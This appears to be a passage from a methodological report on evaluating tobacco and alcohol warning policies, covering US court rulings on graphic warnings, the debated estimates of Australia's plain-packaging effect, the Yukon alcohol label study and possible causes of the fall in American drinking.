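Evaluators would learn more from many places adopting a warning at different times. Irvine and Nguyen suggest letting individual American states replace one of the two pictures on a pack with a message that encourages smokers to switch to less harmful products. Evaluators could compare states that did so with states that did not. This would test the new message against a second picture, but not show the effect of having pictures at all.

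### Court rulings on the American warnings

The uncertainty about Canada had legal consequences in the United States. The FDA's 2011 rule required nine pictures and the phone number of a service that helps smokers quit. Tobacco companies sued, arguing that the rule violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing them to carry the government's message. The D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court in Washington, required the government to prove that the pictures would "directly and materially" advance a substantial interest.

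The FDA's stated interest was reducing smoking. Much of its evidence concerned earlier steps, such as thinking about the risks or wanting to quit, which it argued would lead to less smoking. In August 2012 the court struck down the rule, holding that the FDA had presented no data showing that the pictures would reduce smoking rates (Justia, *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co., et al. v. FDA, et al*, 2012). The ruling concerned whether the FDA had proved its case, so it does not establish that the pictures would have failed.

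The FDA's next rule, *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2020), had a different purpose. It aimed to improve public understanding of the harms of smoking, and the FDA stated that reducing smoking was not its purpose. The new purpose made the evidence easier to provide, because researchers can test understanding directly. The FDA ran two quantitative studies before issuing the rule.

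A Texas district court rejected the new rule on First Amendment grounds in December 2022, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, reversed the decision in March 2024. The law had already become more favourable to the FDA in 2014, when the D.C. Circuit overruled part of its 2012 decision and allowed a more lenient test for factual warnings, even those not meant to prevent deception.

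The companies then challenged the FDA's authority. Congress had listed nine warning statements in a 2009 law, but the FDA's 2020 rule required eleven. The Texas court put the rule on hold in January 2025, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that order on 18 August 2026. Judge Willett (2026), in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration*, wrote that the FDA probably had no power under the statute to increase the number of warnings. The ruling was preliminary and did not depend on whether the warnings work.

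In 2012 the FDA had lost because it could not prove that the warnings affected smoking. Under the new purpose it chose not to claim such an effect, but that choice weakened its argument against delay. The court reasoned that postponing the rule would do little harm because the rule's goal was "informative rather than behavioral".

A second order blocks the rule. In August 2025 a federal court in Georgia struck it down in a case brought by Philip Morris, because the FDA had not disclosed important data when it asked for public comment. The FDA appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Law360's *Philip Morris USA Inc., et al v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* reports that in April 2026 R.J. Reynolds and other companies objected in the appeal to exempting only Philip Morris from the warnings, because smokers might assume that its cigarettes were safer. The Eleventh Circuit had not ruled by early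 December 2026. If the FDA loses, a replacement rule could take years, according to JD Supra's *FDA Takes Cigarette Graphic Health Warnings Fight to Eleventh Circuit*.

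## Separating measures that start together: Australia's plain cigarette packs

Comparing two countries can account for influences they share, but it cannot separate the effects of two measures that one of them introduces together. In late 2012 Australia became the first country to require plain cigarette packs. According to the McCabe Centre for Law and Cancer's *The Australia – Plain Packaging disputes at the WTO* (2021), the law banned logos, brand imagery and promotional text, and left only the brand and product name in standard lettering. The picture warnings also grew, from 30% of the front of a pack to 75%. Manufacturers had to comply with the packaging law from 1 October and shops from 1 December. The government then raised tobacco tax by 12.5% in December 2013 and again in September 2014.

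### Why no regression can separate the packs from the warnings

Suppose an evaluator gives each measure its own variable:

Y = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × plain packs + b₃ × larger warnings + error

Both variables are 0 before December 2012 and 1 from then on. Because they are always equal, the data can only show the sum of b₂ and b₃. If the whole change cut smoking by 0.55 percentage points, the equation fits equally well with −0.55 for the packs and 0 for the warnings, with −0.25 and −0.30, or with −0.85 and +0.30. Statisticians call this perfect collinearity. Surveying more people does not help, because the two variables would be equal for every additional person too. If the evaluator leaves out the warnings variable, the equation gives a single estimate, but it is still the combined effect of both measures.

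The measures may also have reinforced each other, since one purpose of plain packs was to make the warnings more noticeable. Suppose that plain packs alone would cut smoking by 0.1 points, larger warnings alone by 0.2, and both together by 0.55. Dropping the plain packs would then lose 0.35 points of the benefit, and dropping the larger warnings would lose 0.45. These losses add up to 0.8, more than the whole effect, so there would be no single correct way to divide the credit.

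The tax rises are easier to separate because they came later, but the December 2013 rise came only twelve months after the packaging change.

### The Australian government's estimate

In the study for Australia's health department, Chipty estimated the effect of the packs and warnings together. The study used responses from 794,750 people aged 14 and over to the research company Roy Morgan's monthly survey between January 2001 and September 2015. The model used each person's age, sex, education, work, income and state to predict whether they smoked, along with a straight-line time trend and an indicator for each national policy. The preferred version left out October and November 2012, when shops were selling both kinds of pack.

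Smoking prevalence averaged 17.2% in the 34 months after the change. The model predicted 17.8% without the change, a difference of 0.55 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.095 to 1.01). That is about a quarter of the 2.2-point fall from the previous 34 months. Other start dates gave estimates of 0.50 to 0.56 points.

Chipty did not convert the other coefficients into percentage points. If they convert at the same rate as the packaging coefficient, they come to roughly the following:

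| Variable | Approximate effect on smoking | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture warnings, March 2006 | +0.05 points | 0.80 |
| 25% tax rise, April 2010 | −0.8 points | Below 0.001 |
| Plain packs and larger warnings, 2012 | −0.55 points | 0.02 |
| 12.5% tax rise, December 2013 | −0.5 points | 0.08 |
| 12.5% tax rise, September 2014 | −0.5 points | 0.08 |
| Time trend | −0.1 points a year | 0.05 |

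The packaging estimate depends on the tax variables. Each tax rise has its own indicator, so the model attributes any drop in the level of smoking from December 2013 to taxes. The packaging estimate therefore comes mainly from comparing the twelve months before the December 2013 tax rise with the period between April 2010 and September 2012. If the packs had a growing effect, the model would attribute some of that growth to taxes. Without the tax indicators, the model would instead attribute some of the effect of taxes to the packs. The two later tax rises account for about another 0.5 points, averaged over the 34 months, and much of that would be counted as an effect of the packs.

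The estimate depends even more on the underlying trend. The midpoints of the two periods are almost two years apart, so each extra 0.1 points a year of underlying decline would reduce the packaging estimate by about 0.2 points. An underlying decline of roughly 0.4 points a year would reduce the estimate to zero. The trend in the model is only about 0.1 points a year because the model attributes much of the actual decline to taxes and changes in the population, such as the rise in the share of people with tertiary education from 45.9% to 50.6%.

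Chipty thinks the true effect is probably larger than 0.55 points, because packs that gradually discouraged smoking would also steepen the trend. The same reasoning could explain why the model finds no effect of the 2006 picture warnings. But a trend that was already steeper for other reasons would look the same.

### Rival analyses of the same survey

Philip Morris International paid for the best-known opposing analysis and supplied its data on adults. Kaul and Wolf (2014), in *The (Possible) Effect of Plain Packaging on Smoking Prevalence in Australia*, used about 700,000 responses to the Roy Morgan survey, ending in December 2013. They fitted a straight line to smoking prevalence from July 2004 to November 2012, which fell by 0.54 percentage points a year, and extended the line for 13 months. Prevalence was below the line in seven of those months and above it in six, and averaged 0.16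 points below it. Only December 2012 was unusually low, and only at the lenient 10% significance level.

Kaul and Wolf calculated that their method had an 85% chance of detecting a true fall of 0.5 points. But they counted it as evidence of an effect if any one of twelve monthly 90% intervals lay entirely below zero. If the packs had no effect, each interval would still have a 5% chance of lying below zero, so at least one of the twelve would do so about 46% of the time. The 85% figure is partly a result of this high false-positive rate.

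OxyRomandie, a Swiss anti-smoking group, complained to the University of Zurich, which had published Kaul and Wolf's working papers. The university commissioned a reassessment, *Methodological Report on Kaul and Wolf's Working Papers* (Jann, 2015). Using the same data and the same July 2004 start date, Jann estimated a fall of 0.15 points among adults, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.69 to a rise of 0.38. With this much uncertainty, a conventional test would detect a true fall of 0.5 points only about 45% of the time. Choosing a later start date changed the estimate little, but choosing an earlier one increased the estimated fall until it became statistically significant. Jann gave the larger estimates little weight because a straight line fits the early years poorly.

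Diethelm and Farley (2015), in *Refuting tobacco-industry funded research*, could not get the original data, so they reconstructed the monthly figures from the published graphs. They kept all 13 years and added variables for the 2010 tax rise and for the share of Australians covered by comprehensive smoking bans, which rose from 2% to 99% between January 2006 and November 2007. Using a logistic model, they found that the odds of smoking fell by 3.7% after the packaging change (95% interval 1.1% to 6.2%). With about 18.5% of people smoking, that is a fall of roughly 0.6 percentage points. The research had no specific funding, but Diethelm had written OxyRomandie's complaint.

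| Analysis | Who paid | Underlying decline per year | Estimated fall after the packaging change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaul and Wolf | Philip Morris International | 0.54 points | 0.16 points, not significant |
| Jann | University of Zurich | 0.54 points | 0.15 points (−0.38 to 0.69) |
| Diethelm and Farley | No specific funder | About 0.3 points | About 0.6 points (0.2 to 1.0) |
| Chipty | Australia's health department | About 0.1 points | 0.55 points (0.095 to 1.01) |

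The confidence intervals overlap, so the results are closer than the conclusions drawn from them. Most of the disagreement is about how to treat the decline in smoking before 2012. Diethelm and Farley accuse the industry-funded authors of circular reasoning. If earlier taxes and smoking bans caused that decline, projecting it forward assumes that smoking would have kept falling as fast without any new measure.

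This is a good objection, but the alternative has a similar weakness. Adding several downward steps to a falling series flattens the remaining trend, whether or not the policies caused the steps. Jann found that the decline in adult smoking had been speeding up, and an evaluator could fit that acceleration with a curve or with a series of policy effects. Australian states and territories adopted smoking bans at different times, from January 2006 in Tasmania to July 2010 in the Northern Territory. Comparing them could therefore help show how much of the earlier decline the bans caused.

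### New Zealand as a comparison

In *The effectiveness of plain packaging in discouraging tobacco consumption in Australia*, Underwood, Sun and Welters (2020) compared Australia with New Zealand, which did not introduce plain packs until 2018. Their difference-in-differences study covered five years after the Australian change. They found no significant effect on how many people smoked. Spending on tobacco fell, but each smoker bought more cigarettes. They concluded that smokers who could no longer see much difference between brands had switched to cheaper ones and then smoked more. In passages reproduced in *Does Plain Packaging Regulation Reduce Smoking?*, they acknowledge that their estimates combine the effects of plain packs and larger warnings. They argue that the warnings are unlikely to explain the switch to cheaper brands, because the warnings grew on both expensive and cheap packs.

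Several critics objected to how Underwood and colleagues handled taxes, in comments collected for the Science Media Centre's *Australia's plain tobacco packaging didn't reduce number of smokers*. The study's model left out price because it was too closely correlated with the time trend. New Zealand raised tobacco tax by 10% in January of 2011, 2012 and 2013, or 33% in total, while Australia had no real increase between April 2010 and December 2013. If the New Zealand taxes reduced smoking, the comparison understates any benefit of the Australian packs.

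This criticism is strongest for the first year. From December 2013 Australia was raising its own taxes, which would make the packs look more effective. The five-year result is therefore hard to interpret as an effect of the packaging, in either direction.

The evidence on switching to cheaper brands is also mixed. *Real-world research on the effects of plain packaging* (Greenhalgh and Scollo, 2019), published by the anti-smoking charity Cancer Council Victoria, reports that more Australian smokers chose cheap brands after the change, but that the prices smokers paid also went up, most of all for premium brands.

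Wayne Hall, an addiction researcher who commented on the study, noted that earlier evaluations had come either from supporters of plain packs or from researchers funded by the tobacco industry, and that their findings matched their positions. Underwood and colleagues had no specific funding and declared no conflict of interest. That removes one reason to doubt their findings, but their analysis still leaves out taxes.

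### The trade dispute

Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Indonesia challenged the Australian law at the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that it restricted trade more than necessary to protect health. *How Trade-Restrictive Is Standardised Packaging?* (Buzard and Voon, 2020) says the tobacco industry openly supported the four countries. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites reports that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International gave legal and financial help to Honduras and the Dominican Republic. Chipty gave evidence for Australia.

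The WTO case depended heavily on whether the plain packs worked. The panel reasoned that the packs restricted trade by reducing smoking, and therefore imports. Buzard and Voon point out that any equally effective alternative would restrict trade at least as much.

The panel asked whether smoking and cigarette sales had fallen, whether they had fallen faster after the change, and whether the packaging explained the difference. It ran its own statistical tests on both sides' models and preferred Australia's. One objection to the complainants' models was their use of a curved trend, which can bend downwards to fit a sudden fall and leave little for the packaging variable to explain. The panel also examined multicollinearity, where explanatory variables move so closely together that a model cannot reliably separate their effects, and non-stationarity, where a series drifts over time instead of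 varying around a stable level. Two drifting series can appear related when they are not.

In June 2018 the panel rejected all the complaints. It found that smoking had declined faster after the change and that plain packs and larger warnings together had contributed. It accepted that the evidence could not separate their effects.

Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the outcome in June 2020. The McCabe Centre for Law and Cancer explains that it found two errors in the handling of the statistics:

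- The panel had preferred Australia's model of cigarette consumption partly because it believed that Australia's expert had corrected a flaw in the treatment of tobacco's cost. The flaw was still there, so the Appellate Body set aside the finding that the packaging change explained the faster fall in consumption.
- The panel should have let both sides comment on its tests for multicollinearity and non-stationarity.

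According to a WTO summary, the Appellate Body did not consider these problems serious enough to overturn the finding that the measures contributed to public health. The finding on smoking prevalence still stood, as did the findings that consumption had fallen and that its decline had accelerated.

The ruling does not establish how large the effect was. The complainants had to prove that plain packs made no contribution or that a less restrictive measure would work equally well, so Australia could win even if the contribution was small. The panel also considered evidence only up to March 2016, which is early for a measure that works mainly by discouraging young people from starting to smoke.

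### Countries that changed only the packs or only the warnings

Policies often overlap in time. *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate* (Matthay, Hagan and colleagues, 2021) examined 13 databases of social policies, including tobacco laws. For 65% of the policies, other policies explained more than 90% of the variation in where and when each one applied. This overlap increased the variance of the estimated effects by a median factor of 57, which makes standard errors about 7.5 times as large. A companion paper, *What to Do When Everything Happens at Once*, found that only 17 of 55 studies of social policies and health reported checking for other policies introduced at the same time.

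Evaluators can avoid the problem by estimating the combined effect of the measures, as Chipty did. That is enough for a government deciding whether to adopt them all together. But a government that already has large warnings needs to know what plain packs would add, which requires evidence from places that introduced the measures separately.

Norway and Canada switched to plain packs but kept their old warnings. England introduced plain packs and larger warnings together, while Germany, Greece, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Spain enlarged the warnings on branded packs. Greenhalgh and Scollo summarise the results:

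| Country | Change to packs | Smokers' response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | Plain packs, old warnings | No increase in how noticeable the warnings were |
| Canada | Plain packs, old warnings | No change in the warnings' effectiveness; dislike of the pack's appearance rose from 29% to 45% |
| England | Plain packs, larger warnings | Share who noticed the warning first rose from 24% to 52%; dislike of the pack's appearance rose from 16% to 53% |
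| Six other European countries | Branded packs, larger warnings | Warnings became less noticeable than in England, and dislike of the pack rose less |

These results suggest that plain packs make a warning more noticeable mainly when the warning is also new or larger. If so, the two measures reinforce each other, and part of the effect of the Australian change came from combining them. Canada's results also suggest that plain packs alone make cigarettes less appealing.

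The comparisons are weaker evidence about smoking, because they measure what smokers noticed and liked, not whether they quit. Greenhalgh and Scollo also describe a study in England that found that smoking fell more than expected after plain packs began to appear in May 2016. But like the Australian estimate, this one includes the effect of the larger warnings.

### A weighted comparison for California's Proposition 99

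When no single place makes a good comparison, evaluators can combine several, a method called synthetic control. In its best-known application, *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) studied California's Proposition 99. The law added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes from January 1989 and used some of the revenue for an anti-smoking media campaign.

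They began with 38 other states, leaving out those that had introduced large anti-smoking programmes or large tax rises of their own. They then gave each state a weight of zero or more, with all the weights adding up to 1. They chose the weights so that the combination resembled California before 1989 in cigarette sales, prices, income, the share of young people and beer consumption. The estimated effect in each later year is:

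Effect = California's sales − (weight₁ × sales in state 1 + … + weight₃₈ × sales in state 38)

The weighted combination of states that best matched California was about 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut, with almost no weight on the others. In 1988 Californians bought 90 packs per person, compared with 92 in the weighted combination and 114 in the simple average of the 38 states. By 2000, sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the weighted combination. From 1989 to 2000, they were lower by an average of almost 20 packs, or about 25%.

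To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the other 38 states as if it had passed the law in 1989. For each state, they divided the size of the gap after 1989 by the gap before. California had the largest ratio of the 39 states. If the law had no effect and every state was equally likely to rank first, the probability of this result would be 1 in 39, or about 2.6%.

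Like a difference-in-differences estimate, a synthetic control estimate can include the effects of other changes in California in 1989, however closely the earlier years match. If Californians avoided the tax by buying cigarettes in Nevada, the law's effect would look too large, because sales would rise in a state that makes up almost a quarter of the comparison.

The method also estimates the effect of Proposition 99 as a whole. It cannot separate the tax from the media campaign, because California introduced both and the comparison states introduced neither. Hu, Sung and Keeler (1995), in *Reducing Cigarette Consumption in California*, could separate them because campaign spending varied from quarter to quarter while the additional tax stayed at 25 cents. They estimated that between the third quarter of 1990 and the end of 1992, the tax reduced sales by 819 million packs and the campaign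 by 232 million.

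## Finding a fair comparison for alcohol warning labels

Researchers studying California's tobacco law could build a comparison from 38 other states. They could not do this for the American alcohol label, because Congress required it on every container in the country from 18 November 1989. The label says that women should not drink during pregnancy because of the risk of birth defects, and that alcohol impairs driving and may cause health problems. With no unlabelled states, researchers mostly compared drinkers after the label with drinkers before it.

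### Awareness rose, but drinking hardly changed

*Fetal Alcohol Syndrome Prevention Research* (Hankin, 2002) reports that, in national telephone surveys, the share of adults who said they had seen the label in the past year rose from 21% in 1990 to 51% in 1994.

Some people also remember labels that do not exist. *FAS Prevention Strategies* (Hankin, 1994) reports that in June 1989, five months before the law took effect, about 31% of pregnant women at a Detroit clinic said that alcohol carried a warning. Some may have assumed so because cigarettes carried one. Almost two years after the law took effect, the figure was 57%. If 31% would have said so anyway, the label accounts for only about 26 points of the 57%.

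The same clinic provided the best evidence on drinking during pregnancy. Its patients were inner-city African-American women, mostly on welfare, and few other health campaigns reached them, so any change had fewer competing explanations. Lighter drinkers, who drank less than half an ounce of pure alcohol a day, began to cut back in July 1990. The reduction was 0.05 ounces of alcohol a week, or about a twelfth of a can of beer. Heavier drinkers, whose babies were at greatest risk, did not cut back. A later analysis of 21,127 women who attended between 1986 and 1995 found that drinking had risen again by 1992.

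The eight-month delay is plausible because old stock sold slowly. In an informal survey of shops seven months after the law took effect, 14% of beer containers and 70% of liquor bottles still had no warning. But the starting month seems to have been chosen from the data rather than fixed in advance, so the dip may be due to chance.

*The Alcohol Warning and Adolescents* (MacKinnon, Nohre and colleagues, 2000) reports surveys of more than 32,000 American students in 10th and 12th grade over the label's first five years. Awareness of the label rose for about three and a half years and then levelled off. The researchers found no beneficial change attributable to the label in students' beliefs about the risks, their drinking or their driving after drinking.

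As with cigarette packs, the heaviest users have the most chances to see the label, so comparing people who have and haven't seen it can make the label appear to encourage drinking. In a 1995 survey of Detroit women, 52% of drinkers had seen the label, against 18% of abstainers. *Longitudinal relationship between the alcohol warning label and alcohol consumption* (MacKinnon, 2001) tested which came first, using surveys of 649 adolescents at three yearly intervals. Earlier drinking predicted later exposure to the label, but earlier exposure did not significantly predict later drinking.

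### A falling trend and a new tax

National sales figures cannot establish the label's effect either, because consumption began falling years before the label was introduced and later rose while the label was still on every container. According to Pew Research Center, yearly consumption peaked in the early 1980s at 3.28 gallons of pure alcohol per American aged 21 or over and reached a low of 2.45 in the late 1990s. By 2021 it had risen to 2.83 gallons.

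Federal alcohol taxes rose on 1 January 1991, less than 14 months after the label appeared. Congress raised them because of budget deficits, according to Jackson's Congressional Research Service report, *Federal Excise Taxes Imposed on Alcohol Products*, so the tax increase is a confounder rather than a result of the warning. The beer tax doubled to $18 a barrel, which added about 16 cents to a six-pack, while the tax on spirits rose by 8%.

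Buyers also rushed to stock up on spirits before the tax increase, and a larger fall in sales followed, according to the TTB, the federal agency that collects alcohol taxes. An analyst using an interrupted time series that ignored the tax could mistake that fall for a delayed response to the label. The Detroit result is less vulnerable to this error because lighter drinkers began cutting back six months before the tax rose.

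Because labels arrived slowly, most beer carried the warning in mid-1990 and most liquor did not. An evaluator could have checked whether beer sales fell relative to liquor sales before the tax affected either. However, many people drink both, and the difference in labelling would have lasted only a few months.

### An experiment in one liquor store

The American label was small, plain text that never changed. To test whether more noticeable labels would do better, a Canadian team ran a study in Whitehorse, Yukon's capital, which had about 28,000 residents and one government liquor store. Vallance's *Testing the Effectiveness of Enhanced Alcohol Warning Labels* describes three bright yellow labels with red borders. One stated that alcohol can cause cancer, including breast and colon cancers. Another gave Canada's low-risk drinking guidelines, and the third showed how many standard drinks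 were in the container.

The new labels replaced a small pregnancy warning that Yukon had used since 1991, so the study estimates the effect of improving warning labels rather than introducing them.

*The Effects of Alcohol Warning Labels on Population Alcohol Consumption* (Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed monthly sales for 28 months before the labels began in November 2017 and 14 months from then on. Staff put about 300,000 labels on containers, covering 98% of the store's sales. Five other areas of Yukon and the Northwest Territories kept their old labels and served as controls. The model adjusted for season, income and the make-up of the population.

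| Products | Change while the new labels were in use | Change in the five months afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −6.3% (−9% to −3%) | −10.0% (−15% to −5%) |
| Labelled | −6.6% (−10% to −3%) | −10.3% (−15% to −5%) |
| Unlabelled | +6.9% (+1% to +13%) | +9.2% (−2% to +21%) |

The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the paper's p-values, because the paper gives confidence intervals for average sales but not for these percentage changes. Whitehorse residents aged 15 and over bought an average of 33 standard drinks a month from the store, so a 6.3% fall is about two drinks a month per person.

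Growing demand for local beer could explain the rise in unlabelled sales as well as the warning labels could. Zhao and colleagues consider the rise a sign that the labels caused the change, since some customers may have chosen unlabelled products to avoid the warnings, and a general fall in demand for alcohol would not obviously increase unlabelled sales. But unlabelled products were mostly small containers, single beers and large bottles of local beer. They made up only about 3% of sales, and their sales had been growing since 2015. The estimated increase was 0.06 drinks per person a month, compared with a fall of almost 3 in labelled products, so hardly any of the lost sales went to unlabelled products.

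### The industry's complaints and the missing cancer label

The Yukon government stopped the labelling after one month, when alcohol industry bodies complained that the labels were "defaming" their products. *Northern Territories Alcohol Labels Study*, a page from CISUR, the University of Victoria institute that helped lead the project, includes emails that industry lobbyists sent to the Yukon Liquor Corporation and that were released under a freedom-of-information law. The government let the study resume in April 2018, but only without the cancer label.

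Only about 47,000 of the 300,000 labels carried the cancer warning. When Zhao and colleagues divided the study into phases, the estimated fall in sales was smallest while staff were applying that warning:

| Period | New labels applied | Change in total sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November–December 2017 | Cancer warning and drinking guidelines | −2.3% |
| January–March 2018 | None | −4.2% |
| April–July 2018 | Drinking guidelines and standard drinks | −11.4% |
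| August–December 2018 | Old pregnancy warning only | −11.9% |

(The paper's discussion gives different figures for the first three phases, of about 3%, 5% and 7%.)

The study therefore provides little evidence about cancer warnings in particular, although people often cite it for this. Some of the later fall might be a delayed response to the cancer label, but the data are not enough to separate that response from the effect of the other two labels.

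### Why did sales keep falling?

Sales stayed down after the new labels were gone, though they should have recovered if labels work by reminding people at the moment of purchase. An unrelated local decline that began in late 2017 would produce the same steady progression, and the published description of the model includes a time trend but no separate trend for Whitehorse.

The researchers suggest that the effect accumulated as customers saw one message after another. They had designed the labels to rotate for this reason, so the explanation partly predates the results. They add that the response may have been delayed, and that the return of the old pregnancy warning may have started new conversations about health. These explanations are possible, but together they could fit almost any result. A recovery in sales would also have counted as evidence for the labels, as a recovery in sales did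 for the American anti-smoking broadcasts.

Sales data from 2019 onwards would help show whether the labels caused the decline. Sales should stay low but stable if the labels changed habits lastingly, or recover if their effect faded. If sales kept falling at the same rate long after the last label, another cause would be more likely.

#### Publicity about the dispute

The halt made national and international news, which may have affected drinkers more than the labels did. Hobin, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Alcohol Labels as a Tool to Communicate Cancer Risk to Drinkers*, surveyed liquor store customers in Whitehorse and in Yellowknife, the capital of the Northwest Territories. The table shows changes from before the labels to two months after the cancer label stopped:

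| | Whitehorse | Yellowknife |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled the cancer warning without prompting | +24.2 points | +0.6 points |
| Recalled it when prompted | +35.7 points | +4.1 points |
| Knew that alcohol can cause breast cancer | +12.1 points | +11.6 points |

Whitehorse customers noticed the labels, but customers in Yellowknife learned almost as much about cancer without them. Hobin and colleagues attribute the learning in Yellowknife to the news coverage, which they argue hid some of the labels' effect on knowledge. The adjusted odds ratio for the difference in knowledge was 1.1 (95% interval 0.7 to 1.5), so the labels may have added a fair amount of knowledge or none.

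The survey also makes the fall in sales harder to explain. Knowledge of the cancer risk rose in Yellowknife, yet sales in the Northwest Territories did not fall. If the labels did reduce sales in Whitehorse, they probably did so other than by raising knowledge of the risk, perhaps by reminding people at the shelf or helping them count their drinks. The local argument over the labels might also have influenced people in Whitehorse more than news of it influenced people elsewhere.

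#### Shopping elsewhere, tourists and cannabis

Whitehorse residents could also buy take-home alcohol from some bars, hotels and private shops. If they moved a few per cent of their purchases there, the government store's sales would fall without anyone drinking less. Vallance reports that the government store handled almost all take-home sales, which limits this explanation, but records from the other sellers would test it directly. Residents might also have shopped in other Yukon towns, which would lower sales in Whitehorse and raise them in the controls. Sales in those towns rose by 2.8%, which was not statistically significant. The estimate for Whitehorse was almost the same, at −6.6%, when measured against the city's own earlier sales.

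The researchers acknowledge that they had no data on tourist numbers. Seasonal adjustment removes the usual summer peak but not the effect of an unusually poor tourist year. Canada also legalised cannabis in October 2018, but alcohol sales had been falling for almost a year by then, and the researchers found no change in them at that date.

#### One treated place

The small number of places is a more basic limitation. Even if Whitehorse had the largest fall of the seven areas, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 7, or 14%. For California's tobacco law the equivalent figure was 1 in 39. As in the comparison of Canadian and American cigarette sales, p-values based on many months of data make the result look more certain than it is. The other Yukon areas were also quite different from Whitehorse, with average sales of 41 to 69 drinks a month.

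The Yukon result is encouraging for large, varied labels, but a single interrupted trial cannot establish that they cut drinking by 6%.

### Explaining the recent fall in American drinking

The share of American adults who say they drink fell from 62% in 2023 to 58% in 2024 and 54% in 2025, then stayed at 54% in July 2026, the lowest level since Gallup began asking in 1939 (*Americans' Drinking Remains at Record Low*, Gallup, 2026). *Gen Z and young millennials are driving a great American drinking decline* (Sanders, 2025) reports that the share who think one or two drinks a day is bad for health rose from 28% in 2015 to 53% in 2025. It was 51% in 2026. Experts quoted in *Americans Are (Still) Drinking Less than Ever Before* (Mosbergen, 2026) point to growing awareness of the health risks.

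In January 2025 the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory on alcohol and cancer and called for a cancer warning on the American label. The share of Americans who drink had already fallen by 4 points in the year before the July 2024 poll. Projecting that fall forward gives 54% in 2025 and 50% in 2026. The actual figure was 54% in both years, so on this calculation the advisory had no effect in its first year and increased drinking by 4 points in its second, which is hard to believe. Two earlier polls are too few to establish a trend, particularly since each poll has a margin of error of 4 points (Gallup, 2026). The margin for a difference between two such polls is nearly 6 points, so the 8-point fall since 2023 is probably real, but either 4-point step could be due to chance.

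The link between health beliefs and drinking is also weaker than it appears. Partnership to End Addiction's *US alcohol consumption hits record low* notes that in the 2025 poll, people who thought moderate drinking was unhealthy were as likely to drink as everyone else. But they were less likely to have had a drink in the past week, and those who did drink had fewer drinks. Health beliefs might therefore explain why drinkers drink less, but they do not easily explain why fewer people drink.

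Several other explanations are possible:

- **Cost.** Inflation has squeezed household budgets. Lower-income adults are less likely to drink, at 43% compared with 68% of upper-income adults in Gallup's combined data for 2024 and 2025. But this gap cannot show whether cost caused the decline, which depends on how much each group changed.
- **Cannabis.** The Spokesman-Review cites a 2020 study in which binge drinking fell more sharply in states that had legalised cannabis. Gallup's 2025 results, however, gave no sign that people were replacing alcohol with marijuana.
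- **Weight-loss drugs.** A small randomised trial published in 2025 found that semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy, reduced how much people with alcohol use disorder drank on the days they drank, but not how many days they drank. If one adult in eight took such a drug and 62% of them had been drinkers, all of them would have to stop drinking to produce an 8-point fall.
- **Generational change.** Young adults are now less likely to drink than older adults. But only about 3% of the adult population turns 18 in any two years. Even if these newcomers were 30 points less likely to drink than the people they replaced, the national rate would fall by only about 1 point. Drinking is also falling among older adults.

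People may also have become less willing to admit that they drink. Researchers can check this against sales records, but the official figures summarised by VinePair end in 2023, when the recent fall in reported drinking in Gallup's polls was only beginning. Between 2022 and 2023, beer volumes fell by about 3% and wine by about 2%, while spirits rose by about 3%.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

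| Explanation | Expected pattern | Data that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health warnings | People change their beliefs first and their drinking afterwards | Repeated surveys of the same people |
| Cost | Larger falls where alcohol prices rose most, especially on low incomes | Household purchases matched with local prices |
| Cannabis | Larger falls in states that have just legalised it | State alcohol sales before and after legalisation |
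| Weight-loss drugs | Drinking falls after people start treatment | Prescription records linked to drinking surveys |
| Generational change | A slow national fall, with little change within each generation | Surveys analysed by year of birth |
| Reluctance to admit drinking | Survey figures fall but sales do not | Sales and tax records |

Several of these causes could be operating at once. Between 2023 and 2025, drinking fell by 11 points among women and 5 among men, according to Advisory Board (2025). Women are more likely to think moderate drinking is unhealthy, which fits the first explanation, but any other cause that affects women more could also explain the difference.

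### Ireland as a future comparison

Ireland passed a law in 2018 requiring cancer warnings on alcohol labels. The rules were due to take effect in May 2026, but in July 2025 the government postponed them until September 2028. The delay gives researchers time to collect several years of baseline data and publish their planned analysis before the labels appear.

Northern Ireland would be a natural comparison because it shares a land border and many of the same media with the Republic. But those links would also expose people there to publicity about the labels, as happened in Yellowknife, and let shoppers cross the border for cheaper alcohol. Analysing sales in border counties separately would show how much shopping had moved. Ireland introduced a minimum price for alcohol in January 2022, early enough to be part of the baseline, but a similar law in Northern Ireland around 2028 could reduce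 drinking there and hide an effect of the Irish labels.

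## Comparing people who saw more or less of a campaign: anti-drug and anti-smoking advertising

A national advertising campaign usually starts everywhere at once, so evaluators may have no place without the campaign to use as a comparison. But some people see far more of the advertisements than others, so evaluators can use an exposure comparison instead. If the advertisements work, people who saw many of them should behave differently from similar people who saw few.

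The main fault of this method is that people who remember advertisements differ from people who do not. Suppose that in an invented town, anti-drug advertisements affect nobody. Half of the 1,000 teenagers have parents who supervise them closely. These teenagers watch less television, so fewer of them remember the advertisements, and fewer try marijuana:

| Teenagers | Tried marijuana, among those who remember the advertisements | Tried marijuana, among those who do not |
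| --- | --- | --- |
| Closely supervised | 10 of 200 (5%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Loosely supervised | 45 of 300 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| All | 55 of 500 (11%) | 45 of 500 (9%) |

In the town as a whole, the advertisements seem to do harm. Comparing teenagers with the same level of supervision removes this false effect, but only if the evaluator has measured supervision. Bias can also make a campaign look more effective than it is, because teenagers who already dislike drugs may pay more attention to anti-drug advertisements. Behaviour can itself affect exposure if trying marijuana makes a teenager more likely to notice advertisements about it.

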